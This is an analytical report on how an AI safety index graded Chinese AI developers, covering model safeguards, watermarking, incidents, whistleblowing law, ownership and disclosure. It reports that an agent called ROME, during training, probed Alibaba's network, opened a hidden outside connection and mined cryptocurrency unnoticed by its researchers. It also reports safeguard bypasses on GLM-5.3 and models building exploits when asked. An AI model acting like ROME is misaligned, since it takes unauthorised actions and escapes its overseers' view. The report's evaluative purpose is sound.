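But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits for flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. There were ten tasks, each allowing up to 300 messages, and the model wasn't told that the purpose was criminal. Security researchers do this work legitimately, so refusing isn't always right, but a criminal can get the same help by leaving out the motive.

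GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. This is consistent with the dashboard's virology scores and is another reason to interpret those scores as failures to refuse.

CAISI did not test the Chinese and American models under entirely equal conditions. It tested Claude and GPT-5.5 with their developers' full protections switched on, including separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous topics. It tested GLM-5.2 without such screening, because someone who runs the model on their own machines would face none. Customers of Z.ai's own service may have more requests blocked. CAISI's choice was a reasonable way to measure what a malicious user can get, but it doesn't show which company trained its model more carefully.

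Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems to have the same weakness. The company planned to strengthen the model's safeguards during a two-week delay in releasing its weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past those safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful. Moonshot, which FLI doesn't grade, has a similar problem. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

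### Open weights, labels and privacy

Three other indicators in Current Harms cover what FLI calls digital responsibility.

The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released their best models without any tamper resistance, meaning technical measures that would make it hard to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Alibaba Cloud released only smaller models this way, much as OpenAI and Google do, so reviewers probably viewed it more favorably than DeepSeek and Z.ai.

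A missing safeguard can lead to more harm when the model is more capable. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before it. Releasing such a model without tamper resistance can therefore do more harm than it could when open models were years behind closed ones.

But FLI counts the same release in a company's favour under user privacy, because it allows private hosting. A hospital that runs GLM-5 on its own computers, for example, doesn't have to send patients' data to Z.ai or anyone else.

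Nearly all the companies give users of their own chatbots weak privacy protection. All nine train on ordinary users' conversations by default, although several exempt business customers. Alibaba doesn't let users opt out of training on their de-identified content. Anthropic lets users opt out, but until August 2025 it required them to opt in before it trained on their conversations. This indicator gives little reason to rank the Chinese companies far below the others.

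Watermarking is the only indicator on which all three Chinese companies beat most Western ones, and they do so because Chinese law requires it. A 2025 national standard requires them to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people. They must also add hidden data to each file, including a tag that marks it as AI-generated, the name or code of the service that made it and a unique number. FLI's grading sheet gives all three a "Yes" because of the standard and mentions that the government has acted against companies that break it. FLI found no text watermarking at Anthropic, xAI or Mistral, and OpenAI had developed a method but not introduced it.

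The "Yes" is generous. FLI says this indicator covers real-world implementation, including how accurate and robust detection is, but its sheet gives no evidence of how well any of the three companies labels its content. The sheet also lists OpenAI's images as having no watermark because they carry only metadata, which people can remove. The Chinese standard requires the same kind of metadata and makes a watermark inside the content optional. The visible labels are a real difference, but they too depend on the company's own service, so someone who generates text with a downloaded copy of V4 can leave them out.

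### Incidents

The safety incidents that FLI lists for the Chinese companies are very different from one another.

In a basic security failure, DeepSeek left one of its databases open to anyone on the internet, without a password. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that it held more than a million records, including users' conversations in plain text and keys that give software access to DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek had no security contact, so Wiz resorted to mass emails and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. Someone closed the database within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied.

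Z.ai's incident was about privacy. China's National Cyber Security Information Centre publicly named Z.ai's Qingyan chatbot for collecting more information than users had authorised. Chinese rules forbid AI services to collect unnecessary personal information, so Z.ai failed to meet its own government's standards as well as FLI's.

Alibaba's incident is the most interesting for AI safety. During a routine training run, an experimental agent called ROME began probing the company's internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall, rather than the researchers running the training, caught the activity. The researchers described the episode in their paper on the system, and FLI's reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it".

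It seems fair to credit Alibaba for publishing the ROME incident. Other developers may have had similar episodes and kept quiet, and marking a company down heavily for publishing one would discourage others from doing the same. But the incident also shows that Alibaba's researchers weren't watching ROME closely enough to notice what it was doing, which is a reason to worry about the company's internal controls.

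Alibaba may also have received some credit by mistake. The grading sheet lists survey answers about emergency preparations under Alibaba's name, but Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the survey, and the answers match Z.ai's. If the entry is a mix-up, reviewers who relied on it would have overrated Alibaba's preparations and perhaps underrated Z.ai's.

None of the incidents listed for Chinese developers involved a death. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind include lawsuits over suicides, and OpenAI's also covers its handling of warnings before a mass shooting in Canada. Cases like these led reviewers to lower the grades of companies with good benchmark scores.

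Chinese chatbots don't necessarily do less harm. American families can sue a developer, and their lawyers obtain internal documents that journalists then report on. Harm to a user in China is less likely to appear on an English-language grading sheet. ChatGPT also has so many users that even a rare failure will produce some terrible cases. FLI doesn't adjust for these differences in reporting or in number of users.

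Military use, the last indicator in the domain, probably had little effect on the Chinese companies' grades. FLI recorded American allegations of military ties, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny, but reviewers explicitly weighed military work only when grading Anthropic.

### Why this was the Chinese companies' best domain

Publishing nothing lowers a company's grade less in the Current Harms domain than in the others. Reviewers can give almost no credit when they find no safety framework or whistleblowing policy, but they can look up Qwen's HELM Safety score whether or not Alibaba responds to them. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were one grade step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in Current Harms, a smaller gap than in any of the other five domains. Across those five, the two Chinese companies each averaged only about 0.7, on the border between a D- and an F.

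Better evidence may also explain why both companies improved. The HELM Safety results that FLI used in Winter 2025 didn't include GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max. Half a year later, reviewers had scores for both companies' models, and Qwen's were excellent.

Chinese law probably also helped. Training a model to make the refusals that regulators require also prepares it for AIR-Bench and much of HELM Safety, which mostly reward refusing openly harmful requests. The law doesn't similarly help a company's grades on whistleblowing or dangerous-capability evaluations.

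These explanations fit DeepSeek less well. Its D- looks too low if it was based mainly on benchmarks. FLI grouped DeepSeek with Mistral as performing much worse than the other companies, but DeepSeek's scores are far better than Mistral's on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. They are also quite close on all four collections to those of Gemini, whose developer, Google DeepMind, got a C. The exposed database, the unprotected weights and the lack of any published response to incidents may account for some of the difference. Reviewers may also have relied on the HELM Safety averages without noticing that Gemini's left out the test it had failed.

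Incidents clearly affected xAI's grade more than benchmarks did. Grok did better than DeepSeek on two of the four benchmark collections and about as well on the others, but xAI got an F after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Meta got a D- with no benchmark scores. So the Chinese companies' C- grades were higher partly because reviewers knew of nothing as bad that their products had done.

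Even if every reviewer had given Z.ai an A in the Current Harms domain, its overall score would have risen from 0.88 to at most 1.27, which is still a D.

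## Whistleblowing policies under Chinese law

Outside tests can show what a released model does, but not whether the company found a danger before release and ignored it. Usually only employees know that. This is why the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives so much space in its index to whistleblowing, the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by insiders. Three of the four indicators in the index's Governance & Accountability domain are about whistleblowing, as are 16 of the questions in FLI's company survey, nearly half of the total.

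In Summer 2026, Z.ai and DeepSeek got an F in this domain and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. FLI found no public whistleblowing policy at any of them.

### What FLI counts as a good policy

One of the three indicators is transparency. A company that publishes nothing about its whistleblowing system is in the lowest tier, and one that publishes parts of it is in the middle. The top tier requires publishing the full policy where anyone can read it without logging in. FLI worries that a private policy can hide restrictive terms. It gives further credit for publishing statistics on how many reports employees made and their outcomes, as companies such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do every year.

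For the quality indicator, FLI's staff score each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, in five groups that count about equally towards the overall score. Most of the criteria come from an international standard (ISO 37002), International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive. FLI added several on AI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at leading AI companies who want to flag risks, helped with the research.

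| Group | What FLI looks for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels (8 criteria) | Several ways to report, including anonymously, for contractors and former staff as well as employees | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Protection (7) | Confidentiality, a list of forbidden reprisals, exceptions to secrecy agreements | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Investigation (5) | Independent and technically competent investigators, deadlines, appeals | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
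| Quality control (5) | Staff training, secure records, outside audits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety (4) | Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework or deception of regulators | 10 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Overall | | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.5 |

Z.ai and DeepSeek scored 0 on all 29 criteria. FLI gives no points where it has no information, so a zero can mean that a company has no policy or that it has one nobody outside the company has seen.

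The last indicator, reporting culture and track record, covers what happens to people who speak up. FLI collects past cases, secrecy agreements, resignations over safety and leaders' remarks about dissent. Its idea of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years.

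### The evidence on the three companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has almost no information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek. It found no policy, no reported retaliation, no disputes over secrecy agreements and no leaks, and DeepSeek didn't answer its survey. A year earlier, FLI's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) had already put the company in the "No transparency" tier.

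Z.ai's public record is just as empty, but it did return the survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) shows that in Summer 2025 Z.ai chose "Prefer not to answer" when asked whether it had a whistleblowing policy, which let it skip the rest of the section. It chose the same option in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026 it chose "No changes since last year", which also let it skip the rest of the section.

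The form also had an option for companies with no whistleblowing policy, which Z.ai did not choose. Z.ai answered no on external testing, but it has neither confirmed nor denied having a whistleblowing policy. A company with a good policy would have had strong reason to describe it, so Z.ai probably has a weak one or none.

Z.ai probably lost more points by refusing to answer FLI's questions than by not publishing a whistleblowing policy. According to FLI, Google DeepMind has no public policy either, but it scored 5.6 because it described its internal rules in the survey. Google DeepMind also chose "No changes since last year" in Summer 2026, but FLI already had its detailed answers from the previous edition.

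Describing a whistleblowing policy to FLI only helps a company's score if the policy is reasonably good. xAI described its policy in Winter 2025 but scored only 1.0. It told FLI that the policy didn't explicitly prohibit dismissal, demotion or any of the other reprisals on FLI's list.

FLI based Alibaba's entire 0.5 score on the Alibaba Group's general Code of Ethics, which directs employees to report violations of the law, the code or company policy to a Compliance Officer and promises no retaliation. FLI links to a copy filed with the US securities regulator in 2014, long before the first Qwen model. FLI gave the code 7 out of 10 for its clear scope and 2 on each of five other criteria.

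FLI's evidence doesn't mention any other Alibaba channel, such as a hotline for reporting corruption. Meta got full marks on one criterion for a reporting line run by an outside provider, so a similar line at Alibaba should count too. But even full marks for both an anonymous channel and an outside provider would raise Alibaba's score only from 0.5 to about 1.0. The larger problem is that FLI found nothing on how Alibaba investigates reports or handles concerns about AI.

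None of these scores changed between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but all three companies' domain grades fell. FLI recorded no new retaliation case at any of them. xAI's policy score didn't change either, and its domain grade also fell from a D to an F. Over the same period, Anthropic published its policy and Meta's score more than doubled, so a missing policy may have looked worse by comparison. As in Risk Assessment, the earlier grades may also have been too generous, because FLI's scale defines an F as "absent or nominal" governance, which fits a company with no known policy.

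### The Alibaba retaliation case

The only retaliation case the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists for a Chinese company happened at Alibaba in 2021. That August, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to FLI, she did so after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Her post spread across Alibaba's intranet and Chinese social media. Alibaba fired the manager, and its chief executive at the time called the affair "shameful".

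In November, Alibaba fired the woman as well, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging the company's reputation. It also dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case. In December, a vice-president who had resigned over the scandal sued her for defamation and denied ignoring her complaint.

This is weak evidence about how Alibaba Cloud would treat an engineer worried about Qwen, because the case had nothing to do with AI and happened five years ago. FLI suggests giving evidence from the past two years twice the weight of older evidence.

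The case is still relevant because Alibaba could use the same grounds to fire an engineer who posted a warning about a model on the intranet. The ten other dismissals may matter even more, since they show colleagues that they can be fired for passing on a complaint. By then, Alibaba had promised no retaliation in its Code of Ethics for years. Either the promise didn't cover a complaint that had become public, or Alibaba didn't keep it.

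Reviewers wrote that Alibaba's track record was inconsistent with its policy, but they still gave Alibaba Cloud a better grade than Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have no recorded cases. Alibaba's code, though short and very general, seems to have outweighed the firings.

### What Chinese law protects

FLI told its reviewers that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, "especially in the area of AI safety". The claim seems right about AI but too sweeping about other areas.

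China has no general whistleblowing law, according to *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in China*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. Private companies don't have to set up a reporting channel, and labour law doesn't specifically protect whistleblowers from dismissal. Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026) adds that, under employment and trade union law taken as a whole, employers are expected to give staff an accessible way to raise concerns. The rules are firmer for enterprises run by the central government, which should set up a whistleblowing platform and announce its contact details, according to Mondaq's *2024 WLG Whistleblower Guide China* (2024). None of the three graded companies is run by the central government.

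Employees have more protection when they report a crime or another violation to the authorities. The Constitution allows anyone to report illegal acts (World Law Group, *2024 WLG Whistleblower Guide*, 2024). According to *Anti-Corruption 2026* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), enforcement authorities must keep the person's identity confidential and, where necessary, protect them and their close relatives. Retaliation can lead to detention or imprisonment. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows anyone to report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's details confidential.

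This protection has limits. A false accusation can lead to civil or criminal liability. The authorities may also have to reveal who made a report if national security or a significant public safety interest is at stake, and a report about a dangerous AI model could easily involve both.

Some fields have stronger rules. The China chapter of the Chambers guide (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists work safety, food and drug safety, and securities. In these fields, the law generally protects insiders who report illegal conduct or major risks in good faith. It requires confidentiality, forbids retaliation and sometimes offers a reward. In May 2025, three government bodies issued a notice on rewarding insiders who report safety problems with drugs and medical devices, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*.

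The government therefore has a model it could adapt for AI. In drug safety, as in AI safety, a company's own staff often learn of a danger long before the public does. FLI lists no comparable scheme for AI developers.

### Secrecy law

Employees who warn outsiders also risk breaching trade secret rules. China's Labour Contract Law lets employers write a duty to protect trade secrets into employment contracts. Under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, commercial information, including technical information, is a trade secret if it is not public, it has commercial value, and its owner has taken steps to keep it confidential. Unpublished test results for a new model would often qualify. The law has no clear exception for people who reveal a secret to prevent harm.

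The rules are harsher when the recipient is abroad. Since 2021, the Criminal Law has had a separate offence of illegally giving trade secrets to foreign organisations or individuals. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases.

The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Information becomes a state secret only through an official classification procedure, so a private company's ordinary test results usually wouldn't qualify, though its work for the military or another government body could. The Criminal Law also punishes people who illegally give foreigners "intelligence", a looser category that can include unpublished information bearing on national security. An employee might not be able to tell in advance whether a finding about cyberattacks or biological weapons counts as intelligence.

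### An engineer with a dangerous finding

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese developer discovers, two weeks before a new model's release, that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Her manager wants to release it on schedule. She could tell someone else in the company, a regulator, a journalist or a researcher abroad.

Nothing in the law stops an employee from warning someone else in the company about a dangerous capability, and this is her safest choice legally. Alibaba's Code of Ethics would direct her to the Compliance Officer. At Z.ai or DeepSeek, no public document says whom she should tell. If the company fired her, she could challenge the dismissal under ordinary employment law but would have no special protection as a whistleblower. The company wouldn't necessarily have to act on her warning. According to CMS, a company that learns of a suspected crime may have to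 report it, but a dangerous capability isn't in itself a crime.

She may contact a regulator, but the protections for doing so mainly cover reports of illegal conduct. China has no binding national rule on extreme risks, so the release might be legal. Her best argument would probably be that the company had done the compulsory security assessment badly. She might get a sympathetic hearing anyway, since Chinese officials have repeatedly warned about extreme risks from AI, but she couldn't count on legal protection.

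An engineer covered by California's SB 53 would be in a better position. According to FLI's summary, the law forbids retaliation against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has passed similar provisions.

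According to CMS, Chinese statutes don't expressly forbid employees from revealing misconduct publicly, as long as they don't infringe other people's legitimate rights. In practice, a company could accuse an employee who went to a journalist of revealing a trade secret or, as Alibaba did in 2021, of spreading false information and damaging its reputation. American companies don't always offer much more protection. Anthropic scored 0 on the criterion for protecting employees who go to the media after other channels fail, and the SB 53 provisions that FLI quotes cover reports to the authorities and within the company.

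Sending test results to a researcher abroad is the most dangerous choice for a whistleblower. If the results are a trade secret, sending them could be a crime even if the whistleblower only wants to prevent harm. The penalties could be much heavier if the authorities decide that the results concern national security.

An employee's warning matters less once a model's weights are public, because foreign researchers can then look for the danger themselves, as the US government's testing centre did with GLM-5.2. But by then nobody can recall the weights. Her information is most valuable in the two weeks before release, when she bears the risk and has little legal protection. A good company policy would help her most at this point, so the weakness of Chinese law is a reason to expect more from the companies.

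### Are the criteria fair to Chinese companies?

Chinese law doesn't prevent a company from meeting most of FLI's criteria. A developer could set up an anonymous channel, appoint independent investigators, promise not to punish honest mistakes and train its managers. It could also tell staff which Chinese regulators to contact. It would have to handle personal data lawfully, but that isn't a serious obstacle.

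The criterion on going to the media would be the hardest to meet. A company could promise not to fire or sue an employee who speaks to a journalist, but the state could still prosecute them. However, a policy that got 0 on this criterion and full marks on the other 28 would still score about 9.7 out of 10.

Law explains part of the Western lead on whistleblowing policies, because American states have begun to require what FLI rewards. Meta told FLI that it was developing a way for staff to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, which is almost the wording of California's SB 53. American companies benefit from legal requirements here much as Chinese companies did in the Current Harms domain, where they got credit for watermarking because their government requires it.

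Publishing a whistleblowing policy isn't normal practice in the West either. *AI安全指数*, a Chinese repost of findings by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), points out that only OpenAI had published its full policy as of Summer 2025, and that it did so after media reports about its very restrictive non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticise the company). Anthropic had also published its policy by Summer 2026, making two companies out of nine. Mistral says it has a formal policy but hasn't published one. FLI gives it the same 0.5 as Alibaba, although its scores on the 29 criteria work out at only about 0.1.

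The Chinese companies have no public whistleblowing policy, which is not unusual in the index. However, Z.ai and DeepSeek have disclosed nothing about their whistleblowing systems, while every Western company in the index has described at least part of its system in public or in the survey.

The reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where nobody has reported any retaliation. The disagreement is hard to settle because the lack of reports could mean that staff raise concerns freely and managers listen, that nobody dares to complain, or that the company settles disputes quietly.

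As with safety incidents, disputes at Western companies are more likely to reach FLI's grading sheets. The entry for Google DeepMind includes a retaliation claim by a Google sales employee in London, which a judge later dismissed. It would be unfair to mark Google DeepMind down just for having a longer list than DeepSeek, whose empty list deserves little credit.

With so little evidence about culture, the grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek depend mostly on their missing whistleblowing policies. FLI is right to care about such policies, but the F's don't show that either company punishes employees who raise concerns. The only documented reprisals at a Chinese company in the index were at Alibaba, which got the best grade of the three.

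Z.ai could probably raise its Governance & Accountability grade with less effort than its grade in any other domain. If it described a policy good enough to earn Google DeepMind's C- in that domain, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to at least 1.04, and its overall grade from a D- to a D. It wouldn't need to test a model or delay a release. It wouldn't need an unusual legal structure either, because FLI lists Google DeepMind as part of an ordinary for-profit company too. But the policy would make employees safer only if Z.ai kept its promises, and Alibaba's Code of Ethics didn't protect the eleven people the company fired in 2021.

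## Ownership, company structure and ties to the state

The remaining indicator in the Governance & Accountability domain covers a company's legal form, its owners and the duties of its directors. Reviewers judge whether these would let the company put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. They focus on legally binding arrangements because a new chief executive can drop a predecessor's safety promises.

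The Future of Life Institute found no such arrangement at any of the three Chinese companies and listed each only as "For-profit company".

### What earns credit

Anthropic's structure is the clearest example of what FLI is looking for. The company is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has five members with no financial stake in Anthropic, and its power to choose directors grows in stages to cover a majority of the board. If investors wanted to rush out a dangerous model, directors they hadn't chosen could refuse. However, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement.

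OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered this structure better than that of an ordinary for-profit company, despite criticism of OpenAI's restructuring.

But a legal form can be easy to abandon. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself as one in court.

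### Z.ai: founders, the stock market and public money

Z.ai trades in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Five of its founders, including Tang Jie, have agreed with three partnerships to vote their shares together. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), this group held 29.84% of the company in July 2026, and a sale of new shares would reduce that to 28.58%. The largest outside investor, Legend Capital, holds about 5.7%, according to Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*. The founders are therefore the most powerful shareholders, but the other shareholders together could outvote them.

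The state has some influence as an investor and a customer. Z.ai had state-owned investors before its listing, according to the investment platform Webull. One backer was an industrial fund of Beijing's Daxing district, which invested 300 million yuan in December 2024. Z.ai also considers the public sector a significant source of revenue and has courted telecoms companies, which are mostly state-owned, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*.

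Pressure from the stock market may matter more. Z.ai sold the new shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly 14 times the price at its listing in January. Lee reported in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* that the company has also announced plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan through a second listing in Shanghai. Investors who pay such prices expect fast growth, and the structure indicator is meant to guard against this sort of pressure. Still, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights only a month after the share sale.

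Listed companies must disclose much about their governance. Before its listing, Knowledge Atlas Technology named nine current and proposed directors, including three independent directors and three members of the founders' voting group. But it isn't public whether the board, the chief executive or the Safety Center decided to hold back GLM-5.3, or who could hold back a future model.

### DeepSeek: one man's company

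Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. Fortune (2026) still described High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner in July, but company records show that Liang also holds a large stake himself. DigiTimes reported that he raised his direct holding from 1% to 34% in April 2026. A partnership held the other 66%. Including his indirect holdings, Liang owned 84.3% of DeepSeek, according to Caproasia's *China $20 Billion AI Startup DeepSeek Co-Founder Liang Wenfeng Increased Share Capital* (2026).

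Liang kept control when DeepSeek first took outside money. The company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Sacra, a research firm, lists Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China's national AI fund among the other investors. The round went through a partnership managed by DeepSeek's chief executive, with a five-year lock-up and an exception for the national AI fund. At the valuation Sacra gives, the outsiders' 30 billion yuan would buy less than 9% of the company.

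Sacra also cites a report of a much larger round in October. Even if outsiders supplied all the money, Liang would probably still own more than half of DeepSeek.

Such concentrated ownership could be good for safety, because Liang can hold back a model even if doing so costs the company a lot of money, and no shareholder could overrule him. But nothing in DeepSeek's known structure obliges him to hold a model back, and nobody else in the company seems able to stop him from releasing one, unless the safety policy that DeepSeek published in December gives somebody a veto. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that he has repeatedly told investors he remains committed to building artificial general intelligence.

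### Alibaba: a division of a listed conglomerate

Alibaba Cloud belongs to Alibaba Group, whose shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. A partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority of the group's directors. Like Anthropic's trust, this partly protects the board from impatient investors, but the managers have no special duty to put safety first.

Alibaba has not made clear whether the Qwen team, its security team or someone else makes the final decision on a release. FLI found a similar problem at a Western developer, Google DeepMind, where it was unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

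### Why the governance grades fell

Changes in company structure don't seem to explain why all three companies' Governance & Accountability grades fell in Summer 2026. Z.ai had gone public since the previous edition, but FLI doesn't mention this in its entry on the company's structure. In its discussion of the domain, FLI reports only what reviewers thought about whistleblowing. It comes closest to criticizing the companies' structure when it says of all three that they have "no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel".

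A comparison of all nine companies also suggests that structure had little effect on the grades.

| Company | Legal structure | Whistleblowing policy score (out of 10) | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with an independent trust | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a for-profit company | 5.6 | C- |
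| Meta | For-profit company | 4.7 | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit company | 0.5 | D- |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation, now owned by SpaceX | 1.0 | F |
| Mistral | For-profit company | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | 0.0 | F |

Six companies have essentially the same entry for structure, but their grades range from C- to F. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have very different structures, but their whistleblowing scores are similar and their grades are only one step apart. This comparison is rough because the two companies' records on treating dissenters also differ.

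Company structure can't explain why Alibaba Cloud did better than Z.ai and DeepSeek. Alibaba's Code of Ethics probably helped, but it can't be the full explanation, because xAI scored higher than Alibaba on whistleblowing and still got an F. Reviewers may have marked xAI down for abandoning its benefit corporation status or for its leaks. The gap may also be tiny because of how FLI rounds.

### State supervision as a check

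A body like Anthropic's trust is meant to let people outside the business restrain it. Defenders of the Chinese companies can argue that the state can already restrain them. The Future of Life Institute lists the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police ministry among the bodies that enforce China's AI rules. A regulator can suspend a service much faster than a trust can replace a board. Officials can also apply gentler pressure through subsidies, tax breaks and public contracts, and a company with as many public-sector customers as Z.ai can't easily ignore them.

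When reviewers graded governance, FLI did little to prompt them to consider whether state supervision is a form of accountability. It described the regulators' powers in a general introduction, but its summary of Chinese regulation for the governance domain is a single sentence about the lack of whistleblower protection.

There are good reasons not to treat the Chinese state as a substitute for a safety trust. Its binding rules mostly don't address catastrophic risks, so a regulator has a clearer basis for stopping a chatbot that produces banned content than one that could help with a biological weapon. Its supervision is also hard to see from outside. Anthropic announces its new trustees and has published their mandate, but outsiders can't tell what officials asked Z.ai about GLM-5 or whether officials have ever held back a model because of an extreme risk.

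Chinese company law requires companies to support the activities of Communist Party organisations, but it isn't publicly known whether these organisations have any say over model releases at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The Chinese state also has an interest in the success of the AI industry it regulates, though it might still stop a model it considered dangerous. It has invested in DeepSeek and Z.ai, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. China's industry ministry helps enforce the AI rules while also overseeing industrial policy.

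American companies also answer to a government. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. FLI gives Anthropic no credit for being subject to that power in its entry on the company's structure. If reviewers counted the state's power to stop a release in China, they would have to count it in the United States as well.

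State supervision probably deserves some credit in the index, preferably under its own indicator. But this credit would hardly change the results. If reviewers weighted the domain's four indicators equally and raised a Chinese company from an F to a C for company structure, its overall score would rise by about 0.08. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would still have a D-, and DeepSeek would still have an F.

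### Alleged military ties and US restrictions

The state is also a possible military customer. The military-use indicator in the Current Harms domain covers what a company supplies to armed forces and the rules and safeguards it applies. Western companies mostly announce their military contracts. Mistral, for example, gets 10% to 15% of its revenue from defence. But the evidence on the Chinese companies is mostly accusations by the US government.

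In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai and ten affiliates to its Entity List, saying their AI research advances China's military modernisation. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and the department refuses by default. Z.ai said it strongly disagreed and that the decision lacked "a factual basis".

Alibaba has one documented link to the defence industry. It co-founded a company with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, in 2015, and the two worked together on satellite navigation in 2019. A White House memo reported by the Financial Times in November 2025 made the more serious accusation that Alibaba provides technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper couldn't verify this, and Alibaba called it "completely false".

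On 8 June 2026, five days after FLI stopped collecting evidence, the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. It had posted a list that included Alibaba in February but withdrew it within minutes, Fortune (2026) reported. The June list added 65 entities, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The listing has a much narrower effect than the restrictions on Z.ai. It bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with Alibaba from late June 2026 and limits indirect purchases from June 2027, according to investingLive (2026). Alibaba replied that it was "not a Chinese military company", according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese*.

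According to Michigan Public (2026), the Pentagon's stated reason was that Alibaba is affiliated with the industry ministry and so helps China's defence industry. The Pentagon cited the same affiliation for the carmaker BYD. This affiliation is very weak evidence about whether the Chinese military uses Qwen. The ministry also helps enforce China's AI rules, so observers could interpret a close relationship with it as either supervision or a military tie.

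The case against DeepSeek is different because anyone can download its models. Norinco unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek in February 2025, and Chinese military hospitals have used the company's models, but neither would have needed its help. A US official claimed that DeepSeek had given China's military and intelligence services more than its open models. DeepSeek didn't respond to questions about the claim. As of June 2026, US officials hadn't put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, although its largest outside investor, Tencent, has been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since 2025.

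FLI labelled the US accusations against Z.ai and Alibaba as disputed and included both companies' denials. It was less careful with DeepSeek, listing the official's claim under "Major Engagements", the heading it used for Western companies' announced contracts. DeepSeek's failure to reply may explain the difference, but it doesn't confirm the claim.

Reviewers could not check the accusations, so it was reasonable not to mark the Chinese companies down heavily. But they did criticise Anthropic for its military work, much of which is public. On this indicator, unlike most of the others, a company can therefore do better by disclosing less.

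## Disclosure practices and signed pledges

Saying little can help a company's score on military use, but it directly lowers its marks in the Information Sharing domain. Of that domain's ten indicators, two cover what a company publishes about how its models should behave, five cover pledges and questionnaires, and three cover how it communicates about incidents, extreme risks and regulation. In Summer 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D, and DeepSeek got a D-.

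This is the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers.

| Indicator | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | The six Western companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | None published | None published | None published | 2 publish them |
| Behaviour specification | None published | None published | None published | 2 publish one |
| G7 Hiroshima report | None | None | None | 3 submitted one |
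| EU Code of Practice | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | 4 signed, and xAI signed one chapter |
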